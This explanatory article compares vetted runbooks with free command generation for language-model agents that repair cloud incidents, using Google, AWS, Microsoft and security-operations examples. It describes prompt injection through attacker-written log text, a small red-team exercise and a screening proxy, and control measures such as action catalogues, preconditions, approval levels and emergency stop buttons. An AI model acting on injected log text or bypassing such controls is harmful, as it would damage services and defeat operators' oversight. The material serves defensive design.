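# Vetted runbooks or free command generation for AI agents that repair cloud incidents

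## What does a remediation agent do, and how can its actions be limited?

A remediation agent is software that uses a large language model to investigate an incident in an online service, then proposes a repair or carries it out. Traditionally, an on-call engineer does this work. When a payment page or a mail server starts failing, the engineer gets an alert, looks through graphs and logs, forms an idea of what broke, and runs commands until the service recovers. Engineers have long automated parts of this work with scripts. A language model can also read material that scripts handle badly, such as free-text logs, tickets, and notes from old incidents, and use it to choose the next step.

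Developers must decide what a remediation agent may do once it has a hypothesis about the cause of an incident. One design gives the agent an action catalogue, a closed list of reviewed procedures and tools from which it picks an entry and fills in the parameters. The other is open-ended command generation, where the agent writes its own commands, much as an engineer does. Many systems fall between these two designs.

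### Incidents and repairs

An incident is an event that makes a service fail, slow down or return wrong answers for its users. Engineers distinguish between mitigating an incident and fixing its cause. Mitigation stops the harm to users, for instance by sending traffic to a healthy data centre. A fix removes the fault so that it does not come back, and may take days longer.

Operators therefore track the mean time to mitigate, and even an agent that only gives advice can shorten it. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that showing on-call engineers at Google a machine-written hypothesis about the cause cut the time to mitigate by 10% in A/B tests. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.) The figure is Google's own and is reported without a sample size.

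When a new release causes an incident, engineers usually either roll back to the previous version or "fix forward" by shipping another change. A rollback requires very little diagnosis, since engineers only need to know that the problem began with the release. But it also removes everything else that shipped since the last good version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this to get worse as AI tools speed up coding, because when dozens of changes ship in quick succession, a rollback may remove a security patch along with the bug.

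### Kubernetes, cloud APIs and runbooks

Many cloud services run on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. The smallest unit in Kubernetes is the pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* defines as one or more containers (packaged programs) with shared storage and network. Pods are disposable. If a machine fails, a controller creates replacement pods on other machines.

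A deployment manages a set of identical pods. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, an engineer declares the desired state, and a controller changes the actual state to match at a controlled rate. The declaration includes a pod template, which specifies what program to run and how much memory it may use. Changing the template starts a rollout, in which new pods gradually replace old ones. By default, at least 75% of the desired pods stay up during a rollout, and Kubernetes keeps earlier revisions so that engineers can restore them.

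Namespaces divide a cluster into separate groups of resources, typically one per team or project. Some objects belong to no namespace, including the nodes, which are the cluster's machines (Kubernetes, *Namespaces*).

Engineers manage a cluster with kubectl, a command-line program. `kubectl get pods` is a read command that lists pods without changing anything, while `kubectl scale` is a write command that changes how many pods run. kubectl often can't reach the databases, networks and virtual machines around the cluster. Programs can create, change or delete those through cloud APIs, which are interfaces the cloud provider offers.

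A runbook is a procedure for a known operational problem. It may be a page of instructions or a program that performs the steps. *AI in SRE* (Malesevic and Heiser), a shorter account of the same Google work, calls runbooks "playbooks" and mentions agents that write new ones from past incidents. A runbook, including one written by an agent, counts as vetted only when people have reviewed and approved it beforehand. An approved runbook can still become outdated. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of operations agents, classifies runbooks as advisory sources and warns that their steps go stale as the systems around them change.

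### The checkout incident

In an invented example, an online shop takes payments through a deployment named `checkout`, which has 12 pods in the `shop` namespace, each running one container. The latest release made some ordinary code changes and also mistakenly cut the container's memory limit from 512 to 256 MiB (a mebibyte, MiB, is a little over a million bytes).

In a quiet hour each container needs about 200 MiB, so the new pods start and become ready. Kubernetes halts a rollout by itself if the new pods never become ready, but these do, so the rollout completes. Then the evening traffic arrives and memory use climbs past 256 MiB. The operating system's kernel kills the container, Kubernetes restarts it, and its memory fills up again. Customers' payments fail if their requests were in progress when the container was killed.

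The 12 pods do not all die together. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that the kernel enforces memory limits reactively, so a container may run over its limit for a while before it dies. An engineer who inspects a failed pod with kubectl finds the reason "OOMKilled" (out of memory) and exit code 137. The pod's status may read "CrashLoopBackOff", which means Kubernetes is waiting between restarts. Documentation from E2E Networks, a cloud provider, lists the same signs for this fault.

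Either of these write commands would end the incident:

```
kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout --namespace=shop

kubectl set resources deployment/checkout --namespace=shop -c=checkout --limits=memory=512Mi
```

`rollout undo` restores the previous pod template, including the old limit and the old code, while `set resources` raises the limit and keeps the new code. Both start another rollout across the 12 pods, and Kubernetes's default settings keep at least nine available during it. Just restarting the pods would delay the problem by a few minutes.

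None of this fixes the cause. The 256 MiB figure is still in the file the shop builds its releases from, so the next release would bring it back.

### The agent's loop

An agent works through such a case in a loop of reading evidence, forming a hypothesis, acting and checking the result. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe roughly this process in AI Operator, the Google agent that responds first to production alerts. An alert starts several investigations in parallel. The agent tests its hypotheses against logs and the state of running jobs, settles on a cause and selects a mitigation. It then waits for a predefined period. If the alert clears, the loop ends; otherwise the agent investigates again and looks for another mitigation. If it cannot find a cause, or the case falls outside its operating boundaries, it gives a human engineer its full investigation history. Google has run AI Operator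 on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no success rate.

Reading evidence well mostly means looking for facts that distinguish between possible explanations. For `checkout`, the cause might be a memory leak in the new code, an unusual surge of customers, or the lowered memory limit. Comparing the pod templates of the last two revisions shows that the limit fell. Comparing memory use this evening with the same evening last week shows whether the program's memory use changed too. If it did not, the lowered limit is the likely cause.

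The last step of the loop, checking whether the repair worked, is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent restarts the pods at eleven at night, as customers go to bed. Memory use falls because traffic has dropped, the alert clears, and the agent wrongly records the restart as a success.

Bilal and colleagues write the loop as a control problem in which nobody sees the system's true state directly:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ),  oₜ ~ O(oₜ | xₜ),  aₜ ∈ Aₖ

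Here xₜ is the true state of the service at time t, oₜ is what the agent observes through its tools, and aₜ is the action it takes. The next state depends on the present state and the action, partly by chance. Aₖ is the authority people grant the agent at autonomy level k, made up of its read tools, its write tools and the checks it cannot bypass. The notation is meant as a vocabulary for comparing systems and is not used to prove anything. The design choice is Aₖ, which the agent's builders set, while P and O describe the world and the instruments.

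### The range of action interfaces

An action interface is the form in which the agent requests an action. The table lists these interfaces from narrowest to widest. Its function names, like the incident, are invented.

| Interface | What the agent produces | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Advice to a person, who does the work | "The last release halved the memory limit. Consider restoring 512 MiB." |
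| Runbook with parameters | The name of a vetted runbook and values for its blanks | `roll_back_release(shop, checkout)`, which confirms that an earlier revision exists, rolls back, and waits for healthy pods |
| Narrow tools | Calls to functions that each do one operation, in an order the agent chooses | `set_memory_limit(shop, checkout, 512)` |
| Filtered command line | Command text, which a program compares with an allowlist before running it | The `kubectl set resources` command above, if the allowlist includes it |
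| Unrestricted shell | Any text that the shell can execute, including scripts | The same command, or a script that raises the limit of every deployment in the cluster |

Reviewers approve a runbook's steps together, in a set order. If an agent is given narrow tools instead, it chooses the order itself, so it can combine functions that each look harmless into a sequence that no reviewer has considered.

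How narrow a tool is depends on the values it accepts. Kubernetes reads `400m` of memory as 0.4 bytes, although whoever typed it probably meant 400 mebibytes. If `set_memory_limit` accepts only a whole number of mebibytes between 128 and 2,048, an agent using it cannot make this mistake, but it also cannot set the limit to 4,096 when that is the right value. A function such as `run_command(text)` also has a name and a typed parameter, but it is not narrow, because the text can be any shell command.

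An allowlist is a list of permitted commands or tools. The agent still composes its own commands, but the system refuses any command or tool that is not on the list.

Companies have chosen different points along this range. Google's agents choose from a filtered registry of mitigation tools, while Microsoft has moved toward broad tools. Bilal and colleagues recommend typed tools of limited scope, rather than broad shell access, as the default.

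### Expression, credentials and approval

People often confuse the width of an agent's interface with two other limits on its actions. The interface determines which actions the agent can express. The agent's credentials, the identity under which its requests reach the cluster or cloud provider, determine which of those actions will succeed. An approval rule determines which must wait for a person's consent.

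*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security organisation OWASP's list of risks in language-model applications, makes nearly the same distinctions. It attributes damaging actions by these applications to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, alone or together.

The commands an agent can write, the permissions it holds and the approval it needs can be restricted independently. An agent with an unrestricted shell and read-only credentials can write a command that deletes `checkout`, but Kubernetes will reject it. Another agent might have just two runbooks but run them under an administrator's account, so a bug in either could affect the whole cluster. If a third agent has a shell, an administrator's account and a rule that a person approves every command, safety depends on how carefully that person reads each command, even in the middle of the night.

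Papapanagiotou and colleagues insist that an agent must never use the standing access of the developer who built it, because one bad prompt could then bring down Google's serving infrastructure worldwide. Google requires a separate identity for each agent, with access granted on demand and limited to what the task needs.

Google's autonomy levels, which run from L0 to L4, are mainly about approval. At L0, monitoring is automated and people do everything else. At L1, the agent investigates and suggests actions. At L2, it can carry out an action after a person approves it. At L3, it can take specific, bounded actions without approval. At L4, it would plan and run a multi-step repair from start to finish. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent's level does not determine how many actions its interface allows, so an L2 agent could have a full shell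 and an L3 agent could have a single runbook.

Few published systems act on their own. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues could classify, eight only read data and diagnose incidents. The other five propose changes or carry them out within limits, and four of them have done so only in controlled settings such as testbeds.

### Four criteria for comparing the designs

Diagnostic reach is the range of faults for which the agent can obtain the evidence it needs. It depends on what the agent can read. If the shop's agent can read only error rates, it can detect that payments are failing but cannot find the word "OOMKilled".

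Predictability is how well one can say in advance which actions the agent may take and what they will do. An action's effects can be uncertain even when the list of allowed actions is known. For example, `rollout undo` restores the previous revision, but its effect on `checkout` depends on what that revision contained.

Blast radius is the set of services, data and users that one action can harm. A bad memory limit on `checkout` stops payments, while deleting the `shop` namespace would remove everything in it. An action's risk also depends on the circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking one group of servers out of the load balancer. That may be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk when the region is at peak load.

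Reviewability is how easily a person or a program can judge a proposed action before it runs. A dry run, which reports what the action would change without changing anything, can help. Supporting material can help too. With each proposal, Bilal and colleagues would give the reviewer the exact change, its preconditions, the checks it needs, a plan for trying it on a small part of the system first, the steps for undoing it, and pointers to the evidence.

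An action can do well on one criterion and badly on another. `kubectl delete namespace shop` has a large blast radius but is easy to review, because any engineer can see at a glance what it would destroy. A 60-line script that searches logs for memory errors may take a reviewer ten minutes to follow, even if it changes nothing.

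## How does an agent choose a vetted runbook and fill in its parameters?

An agent that works from an action catalogue names a runbook and supplies its parameter values, but never writes the command that changes the service. Ordinary software then checks the values and the state of the service, runs the commands that reviewers approved, and measures whether the service recovered. The language model can choose the wrong runbook or the wrong values, and most of the engineering in this design goes into catching those two mistakes.

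### Finding the runbook

A short catalogue of runbooks fits entirely in the model's prompt. When the catalogue is long, a search program usually selects a few candidates first. It converts the alert and each runbook passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then copies the passages closest to the alert into the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

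*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent of this kind at Amazon Web Services (AWS). It handled 232 tickets for one team over 17 weeks. Its instructions required it to search the runbooks before using any other tool, and the search returned five passages. The agent only advised the engineers, who did the repairs. Its first comment appeared after a median of 36 seconds, and it cost about 1.2 cents per incident.

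The search picks its five passages one at a time, by a rule called maximal marginal relevance. In its usual form, the rule gives each remaining passage d the score

λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

where q is the ticket, s is any passage already picked, and sim measures similarity. The second term lowers the score of passages that repeat what the search has already found. D'Antonio and Xie set λ to 0.2, which in this form gives variety four times the weight of relevance. That is reasonable early in an investigation, when several causes are possible, but it also lets in runbooks that have little to do with the ticket.

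The model then reads the candidates and picks one, but similar wording can mislead it. In the checkout incident, the alert mentions pods that restart and run out of memory. The wrong runbook, headed "Pods restarting with OOMKilled", tells the agent to restart them all, and it resembles that alert far more than a rollback runbook that never mentions memory. Catalogue entries therefore need to list the conditions under which they apply, and the agent should choose only after comparing the last two pod templates and finding the lowered limit. The agent also needs to be able to answer "none of these", because a search for the five nearest passages returns five even when none fits.

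### The rollback call

Suppose the faulty release of `checkout` is revision 42 and the one before it is revision 41. A fuller definition of the invented runbook `roll_back_release` might look like this:

```
name: roll_back_release
parameters:
  namespace:    one of [shop]
  deployment:   one of [checkout, cart, search]
  to_revision:  whole number, 1 or higher
  incident_id:  text of the form INC-000000
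preconditions:
  - the incident is open and concerns this deployment
  - the current revision is less than 24 hours old
  - to_revision exists and is older than the current revision
  - no other change to this deployment is in progress
command:
  kubectl rollout undo deployment/{deployment}
    --namespace={namespace} --to-revision={to_revision}
success:
  - all pods are ready within 10 minutes
  - failed requests stay below 1% for 15 minutes, with traffic
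    at least half of what it was at the alert
```

The agent produces only this:

```
{ "runbook": "roll_back_release",
  "parameters": { "namespace": "shop", "deployment": "checkout",
                  "to_revision": 41, "incident_id": "INC-204417" } }
```

The parameter list is the schema, and a program checks the agent's values against it before anything else happens. Commercial runbook systems work the same way. In AWS's runbook format, an author can restrict a parameter to a list of allowed values or to text that matches a pattern, and the execution does not start if a value fails the check. One AWS sample runbook turns on encryption for a storage bucket. The caller chooses the bucket and may choose the encryption algorithm, but the API call is fixed.

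Each numeric parameter needs an allowed range. *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026) describes an agent built for a simulated set of services. A short script checks each configuration change the agent proposes and rejects a database connection pool smaller than 5 or larger than 100, as well as any setting the script's author did not list. The rollback schema sets a lower bound of 1 on `to_revision` because kubectl treats 0 as "the previous revision". Without that bound, a model that wrote 0 to mean "unknown" would trigger a rollback to the previous revision.

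Preconditions test the state of the service, which a schema cannot do. If the agent asks for revision 42 when that revision is already running, the value has the right type and range but fails the precondition, so the call stops. The program should run these tests just before the command, since an engineer may have started another repair while the agent was reading logs.

A precondition is only as reliable as the source of the facts it checks. AWS's Japanese-language guide to the runbook format, *SSM ドキュメントスキーマの機能と例*, includes a sample that runs its uninstall command only if the parameter `action` is "Uninstall" and `confirmed` is true. This is a safeguard when a person sets `confirmed`, but an agent that fills in both parameters is confirming its own request.

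Once the checks pass, the program inserts the values into the fixed command. It should hand each value to kubectl as a separate argument rather than paste it into a line of shell text, so that stray punctuation in a value cannot start a new command.

The success conditions are needed because kubectl reports success as soon as the cluster accepts a change, well before anyone can tell whether payments work again. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls for explicit tests of service health after every change, and a rollback when those tests fail. The traffic condition in the example stops the agent from judging the repair successful when the service looks healthy only because traffic is low.

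If the tests fail, the agent goes back to investigating and uses the failure as evidence. In a walk-through from Google Cloud, a restart does not work. The agent then notices that the restarted job is the only one failing in its group of servers, which suggests that the problem is in the job's own program or configuration rather than in the cluster.

A closed list of actions also makes results easier to measure, because the same action recurs under similar conditions. The best production evidence Zhao and colleagues found in the literature is for Narya, an older system that predicts failures and takes one of a few preventive actions on virtual machines. Its operators measured outcomes for fifteen months. Of the 22 language-model systems in the survey, only two make changes without human approval. Both work within restricted sets of actions, and neither has a controlled result from production.

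### Google's Actus

Google puts the checks in a separate program called the Actuation Agent, or Actus. AI Operator, which investigates alerts and selects a mitigation, must send every change through Actus and cannot run scripts directly against production (Papapanagiotou et al.).

Actus gives AI Operator a filtered registry of available mitigations, such as draining traffic from a location or adding capacity. AI Operator responds with an "EvaluateAction" request. Actus then fills in the parameters the action needs and turns the request into a concrete plan that a program can verify. This moves some of the parameter filling from the model to the control software. The paper does not explain where the values come from, but if Actus looks them up in production records, the model has fewer chances to get them wrong.

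Before running a plan, Actus applies the same checks whether the caller is an agent or a human. It performs a dry run and confirms that the action targets an open incident, so an agent cannot change a service that nobody has reported as broken. It also looks for other actions in progress, because two sensible repairs can conflict, for instance when one agent drains a location while another moves traffic into it. For a drain, Actus also verifies that enough capacity remains elsewhere and enforces a global rate limit.

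Actus can also withdraw an agent's permission to act alone (level L3 on Google's scale). If it finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in production when the agent sends a request, it holds the action and asks an engineer to approve it. How much this helps depends on the threshold. Production is abnormal during almost any incident, so a sensitive threshold would send nearly every request to an engineer, while a lax one would rarely trigger a review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report neither the threshold nor how often Actus downgrades a request.

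While an action runs, Actus polls the infrastructure to check whether it worked. Engineers also have Google's "Red Button", a set of emergency controls that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permission from all agents at once. The controls are meant for large, complex outages in which further automatic changes could make things worse.

Checks of this kind are older than language models. Conference slides by Schulman and Perot (2018) describe a service that takes the name of a system and an intended change, and returns yes or no with a reason. One sample rule forbids changes that affect Google Web Search if its on-call engineer was recently paged. Another blocks network switch upgrades when recent upgrades have broken switches. The service also had a "Big Red Button" because its own configuration could be wrong.

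### A closed vocabulary for security incidents

Some of the most explicit work on this design comes from security operations, where agents respond to break-ins rather than outages. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for a system that collects security events from many machines and responds to them. The model may request one of six "intents": block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a custom script whose text comes from a stored template. It also supplies an argument for the intent, such as the address to block.

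A central manager turns the intent into the right command for Linux, Windows or macOS. It refuses any intent outside the list of six and any argument that does not match the pattern for its type. It then checks that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters with a special meaning to the shell. There is also a cap on the number of actions per cycle and a waiting time before the same rule can act on the same target again.

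The rules are this strict because outsiders write part of what the agent reads. A web server, for example, logs parts of the requests it receives, so a stranger can put text in the logs that reads like an instruction, and a language model may follow it. If the agent writes its own commands, such text could influence any part of them. Under the closed vocabulary, the model outputs only an intent and an argument, so manipulated logs can affect only those two choices.

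A misled agent could still choose to block a real customer's address or disable an innocent person's account. In the online shop, manipulated logs might lead the agent to request a rollback of a healthy service. The preconditions in `roll_back_release` would stop most such requests, since they require an open incident and a recent release. This works only if the program takes those facts from the ticketing system and the deployment records, which outsiders cannot write to. Meesala, a practitioner, similarly treats filtering suspicious log text as an incomplete defence and removing dangerous tools as the stronger one.

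One of two results reported by Koutidis and colleagues concerns a separate screening proxy, which inspects text going to and from the model. On 200 hostile inputs, the model alone recognised 25.0% as attempts at manipulation, compared with 94.5% when the proxy was added. The proxy wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines and raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The test measures only how well hostile text is recognised, so the score would be the same if the agent behind the proxy had an unrestricted shell.

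The evidence for the closed vocabulary itself comes from a small red-team exercise, in which testers played the attacker in three scenarios. The scenarios produced 54 alerts, and the agent requested 41 actions. When the attacker guessed passwords repeatedly, the agent made 36 requests to block the attacker's address, all with the right target. When a malicious program was running, the agent correctly asked to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. When the attacker misused a valid account, the agent should have asked to disable the account but instead asked four times to block an address.

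The system was in manual mode throughout, waiting for a person's approval, and none of the 41 actions ran. Koutidis and colleagues count both errors as contained, since the validator's rules would reject the wrong process target and blocking an address is on the permitted list. That seems generous, because the validator would reject the target only for having the wrong form, and would have accepted the number of another running process. Blocking an address also leaves the problem in place while the misused account stays open. The exercise supports the narrower claim that the model's mistakes stayed within the vocabulary, which includes deleting files.

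### Runbooks written in prose

The runbooks described so far are programs, but many companies mostly have prose guides. When an agent follows a prose guide, the model decides what each sentence means, which tool to call, and often what database query to write. The reviewers who approved the text did not approve the model's interpretation of it. A vetted prose guide therefore restricts an agent much less than a vetted program does, unless the agent's tools also limit what it can do.

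Nissist, one of the two systems with write authority in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, follows troubleshooting guides. It automatically executes the steps for which its builders have provided an action and passes the others to the on-call engineer. Its evaluation was a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents.

*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the most detailed study of prose guides. It examined 92 troubleshooting guides from nine teams, chosen because engineers used them often. Most had between 5 and 15 steps, and some had 30. Database query templates made up about 36% of the text on average, and their mean length was 27 lines.

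Two researchers and two reliability engineers then went through the guides line by line, looking for faults that would trip up an automated reader. This is how the faults divided:

| Kind of fault | Share of all faults | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and precision | 37.4% | A step that does not describe the action, or a condition nobody can measure |
| Database instructions | 27.2% | A query with a fixed time range left in it |
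| Data flow | 20.4% | A value whose source the guide never gives |
| Presentation and structure | 9.9% | Broken formatting |
| Control flow | 5.1% | No way to infer the next step |

Mao and colleagues conclude that most of the guides were not ready for automation. These guides leave out details, such as which table holds the deployment times, that an experienced engineer can supply but a model has to guess.

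The StepFly system prepares a guide before any incident occurs. A language model reads the guide and extracts a step graph, a flow chart without loops in which each arrow is labeled with the condition for taking it. The guide's authors then review the graph. Their review matters because the model extracted nearly every step correctly, but about 9% of the arrows it drew were wrong.

The preparation also turns each query template into a small plugin. Instead of writing 27 lines of query language, the agent calls the plugin with values such as a start time and a region, and the plugin returns the finished query. This applies the same approach, a fixed template with typed parameters, to reading data. In repeated trials, 97.3% of the extracted plugins worked like the original templates, and all the failures came from mishandled escape characters, such as an extra backslash.

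During an incident, a scheduler moves through the graph, starting each step once every arrow into it has been settled and at least one is open. It launches a separate agent for each step, and that agent may work only on that step, which keeps the model from skipping ahead. One guide in the paper deals with drops in availability. The agent finds the most common error in the logs and compares it with known problems. It then checks whether a recent deployment changed the code that raised the error. If so, the guide recommends a rollback. If not, the agent checks whether an upstream service's availability dropped at the same time.

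Mao and colleagues tested StepFly on 15 guides and 80 past incidents. A run counted as a success only if the agent took the same path and reached the same conclusion as the human record. These are the success rates for two of the four models they tried:

| System | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool use | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| TaskWeaver, a general framework with a planner and a code writer | 80.0% | 68.1% |
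| StepFly without query plugins | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| StepFly | 94.4% | 84.4% |

The ReAct agent often stopped midway or wrote faulty queries, and TaskWeaver tended to execute the wrong steps. With GPT-4.1, the plugins added only 2.5 points to StepFly's score, compared with more than ten with the smaller model, so stronger models may need them less.

The 94% figure measures how well an agent follows the right guide for an incident, not whether it can find that guide. Experienced engineers had revised all 15 guides beforehand, for the competing systems as well, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents would perform with guides in their usual condition. StepFly mainly diagnoses incidents by reading logs and metrics, and engineers review its conclusion before they change anything. A prototype at Microsoft runs hundreds of times a week for more than 70 teams. Mao and colleagues report a median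 mitigation time about 34% shorter but don't describe the comparison behind that number.

### Where the design breaks

The agent may pick the wrong runbook. During the AWS study, an internal software library caused an incident that no runbook covered, and the search returned a loosely related page on "dependency issues" that did not help. When an agent only gives advice, an engineer loses a minute reading a bad match. When the agent can execute the runbook, the preconditions have to catch the mismatch, but they cover only the mix-ups that someone thought of in advance. For example, the runbook that restarts pods could have a precondition that blocks it if the memory limit changed that day.

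A parameter can be valid and still wrong. For example, an agent might ask to return `checkout` to revision 37, which exists and is older than the current revision. The command would pass every check but bring back code from several weeks ago. How much damage such an error can do depends on the action. When Google scores AI Operator, it counts a proposed mitigation as correct only if its exact parameters match the human record, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone gets no credit.

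The surest way to stop an agent from setting a parameter wrongly is to remove the parameter. `roll_back_release` could always return to the last revision that ran for a full day without an incident, so the agent would not have to supply a revision number. But engineers could no longer use the runbook to return to any other revision, which they might need to do if that one has a fault that takes more than a day to cause an incident.

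Zhao and colleagues also point out that a procedure that solved an earlier incident can become unsafe after a change in architecture or storage. Suppose the shop's releases begin to alter database tables as well as code. The rollback command still works and its preconditions still pass, but the old code cannot read the new tables. The runbook itself did not change, so nothing prompted a review. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper about documentation for a service's users, describes how documentation can likewise go out of date unnoticed. The only sign may be an agent's wrong answer, which nobody questions.

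Zhao and colleagues propose storing each procedure with its owner, the versions it applies to, and the date it was last validated. D'Antonio and Xie keep their runbooks in a code repository, where every edit is reviewed, but they built nothing to detect outdated advice. Some of the engineers suggested regular audits against the live system. D'Antonio and Xie also warn against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because it can treat a past mistake as a reason to repeat it.

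Finally, the catalogue may have no matching entry. Koutidis and colleagues' vocabulary mostly covers containment, so patching a program or rolling back a configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval. In the AWS case, the on-call engineer solved the incident by intuition and wrote the missing runbook afterwards. The agent could not have drafted the runbook because it had no reference to work from. Over the 17 weeks, that team's documentation grew from 57 files to 80.

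## How does an agent write its own commands, and why do some teams allow it?

In open-ended command generation, the agent has a general tool, such as `run_command(text)`, that runs whatever command the language model writes. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent handles incidents in the Azure cloud. Microsoft moved it toward this design in 2025, after its catalogue of more than 100 narrow tools had become too much to maintain.

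### The command loop

The model learns command syntax in training, because public documentation and forums contain many kubectl examples. It fills in names and numbers from the incident, such as the namespace in the alert or a pod name in the previous command's output. A program runs the command and adds the output, including any error message, to the model's context (the text the model can take into account). The model then writes its next command.

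In the checkout incident, the agent might start with these read commands:

```
kubectl get pods --namespace=shop

kubectl describe pod checkout-7c9d5b6f4-8hn4t --namespace=shop

kubectl rollout history deployment/checkout --namespace=shop

diff <(kubectl rollout history deployment/checkout --namespace=shop --revision=41) \
     <(kubectl rollout history deployment/checkout --namespace=shop --revision=42)
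```

The first command shows that the `checkout` pods keep restarting. The agent copies the name of a failing pod into the second command and finds "OOMKilled" and a memory limit of 256 MiB. It then lists the revisions to see whether the limit is new, and compares the last two. The newer one has a new program version and a memory limit of 256 MiB, down from 512. `diff` is a standard program for comparing texts, so nobody at the shop had to build a tool for this.

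To rule out a memory leak, the agent also needs last week's memory use. kubectl shows only current use, so the agent has to query the shop's metrics store. The query language is probably public, but the shop chose its own metric names, and the model may guess them wrong. If the store returns an error, the agent can try again. An empty result is more dangerous, because the agent may take it to mean memory use was normal.

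The agent then raises the limit and waits for the new pods:

```
kubectl set resources deployment/checkout --namespace=shop -c=checkout --limits=memory=512Mi

kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout --namespace=shop --timeout=10m
```

Suppose the agent had chosen a rollback instead and run `kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout --namespace=shop`. That repair is correct, but the new pods take a few minutes to start, and payments are still failing when the agent checks again. It concludes that the rollback did not work and runs the same command again. The previous revision is now the faulty one, so the second command brings back the 256 MiB limit.

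kubectl reports success both times. The runbook `roll_back_release` would have refused the second call, because another change was still in progress. In the command loop, error messages help the model correct a command that fails, but a valid command that does the wrong thing produces no error.

### Microsoft's hundred tools

*Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025) reports that the Microsoft team began with a catalogue because it did not trust the model in production. The team gave every action a separate tool with its own guardrails. Within two weeks, it had more than 100 tools and a prompt that resembled a policy manual.

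Maintaining the tools became the main problem. When a user hit a case that no tool covered, the engineers added a tool. When the model misused a tool, they added a guardrail, and when the guardrail blocked legitimate work, they added an exception. Requests for changes piled up faster than the team could handle them, and the agent still performed poorly in situations the engineers had not foreseen.

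The same thing could happen on a small scale at the shop. `set_memory_limit` allows at most 2,048 MiB, so someone has to change the tool the first time a deployment needs more. Setting processor limits requires another function, and someone has to retest each function when Kubernetes changes.

Microsoft's engineers then gave the model two tools. One runs any command in `az`, Azure's command-line program, and the other runs any kubectl command.

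They also divided the work among more than 50 specialised agents, each responsible for one Azure service. When a problem went beyond an agent's expertise, it handed the case and its findings to another agent. Problems that needed more than four handoffs almost always failed. Each agent had information about only the few agents it could call directly, so a user might hear that the system could not help even when the right specialist was three handoffs away. Some agents passed a case back and forth without progress. Others kept investigating symptoms in their own service when the cause was elsewhere.

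The drop after four handoffs is steeper than independent errors would easily explain. If each handoff worked 90% of the time, five in a row would all succeed 59% of the time. One explanation in the post is that a badly instructed agent fills the shared context with confused results, which mislead the other agents. But problems that cross five services are probably also harder to begin with.

The team merged the specialist agents into a few generalists with five core tools, including `az` and `kubectl`. It moved the specialist knowledge out of the prompts and into files that an agent opens when it needs them.

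### Three reasons for wide tools

One of sanchitmehta's three reasons for preferring wide tools is that they use less context, because the model has to read the description of every tool in its prompt and a few descriptions are much shorter than a hundred. This applies equally to tools that read systems and tools that change them. But a team could also save context by keeping a long catalogue of tools and having a search program add only the relevant ones to the prompt. Microsoft tried to load tools only when needed by using the specialised agents, which failed at routing cases to one another. A plain search over tools would not require that routing.

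Wide tools also give the agent every `az` and kubectl command, including the many operations that nobody had wrapped in a tool. This is a strong reason to allow them for reading, because the evidence for an unforeseen fault is often somewhere nobody expected, and a useless query usually takes only a few seconds. Allowing them for changing systems also has a benefit, but it carries a serious risk because some of these commands delete databases and clusters.

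The third reason is that the model's training data includes many examples of these command-line programs, whereas a custom tool is new to it and has to be described in the prompt. This familiarity helps the model write commands that run, whether they read the system's state or change it. It helps less with judging whether a change is wise. For example, the second rollback of `checkout` was a mistake even though the kubectl command was valid.

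The post's main example is a failed deployment of the team's own Azure OpenAI infrastructure. Nobody had prepared a workflow for it. The agent read the deployment logs, found a quota error, looked up the subscription's limits, identified the right category of support request and filed a ticket. An email the next morning confirmed the higher quota. The old design could not have done this, because it had no specialist for that service and no tool for support requests.

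This is good evidence that wide tools help with investigation but weak evidence about repairs, because the agent's only change was to add a ticket to a support queue rather than raise the quota itself.

The team also improved how the agent reads metrics. It used to put long series of metrics into the context and ask the model to find anomalies, which was its largest source of tool failures. It then had the model write short analysis programs and showed it only their results. Tool failures in this area fell to zero, though that count presumably leaves out programs that ran properly but led to a wrong conclusion.

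None of this shows how much the wide tools contributed, because Microsoft changed the tools, the agent structure and the context handling together. No test reported by sanchitmehta varied just one of these, and the general claim that the agent became more reliable has no figure to support it. Dropping 50 specialised agents might account for most of the gain.

The upkeep problem also depends on scale. Azure has hundreds of services, and the agent's customers may use any of them. A company with a dozen services might need 20 narrow tools, and its catalogue might never become unmanageable.

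### The follow-up in 2026

By March 2026 Microsoft had gone further, according to *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026). The agent now works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run any shell command or Python program and install software. Source code, runbooks and notes from earlier investigations appear there as files, which the agent searches with ordinary commands.

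The main result is an "Intent Met" score, for which on-call engineers judge whether an investigation addressed the actual root cause. On novel incidents, the score rose from 45% to 75% after the team arranged the agent's material as files. The post gives no sample size, and access to source code may explain part of the rise. Because the score measures diagnosis, an agent could do well on it without repairing anything.

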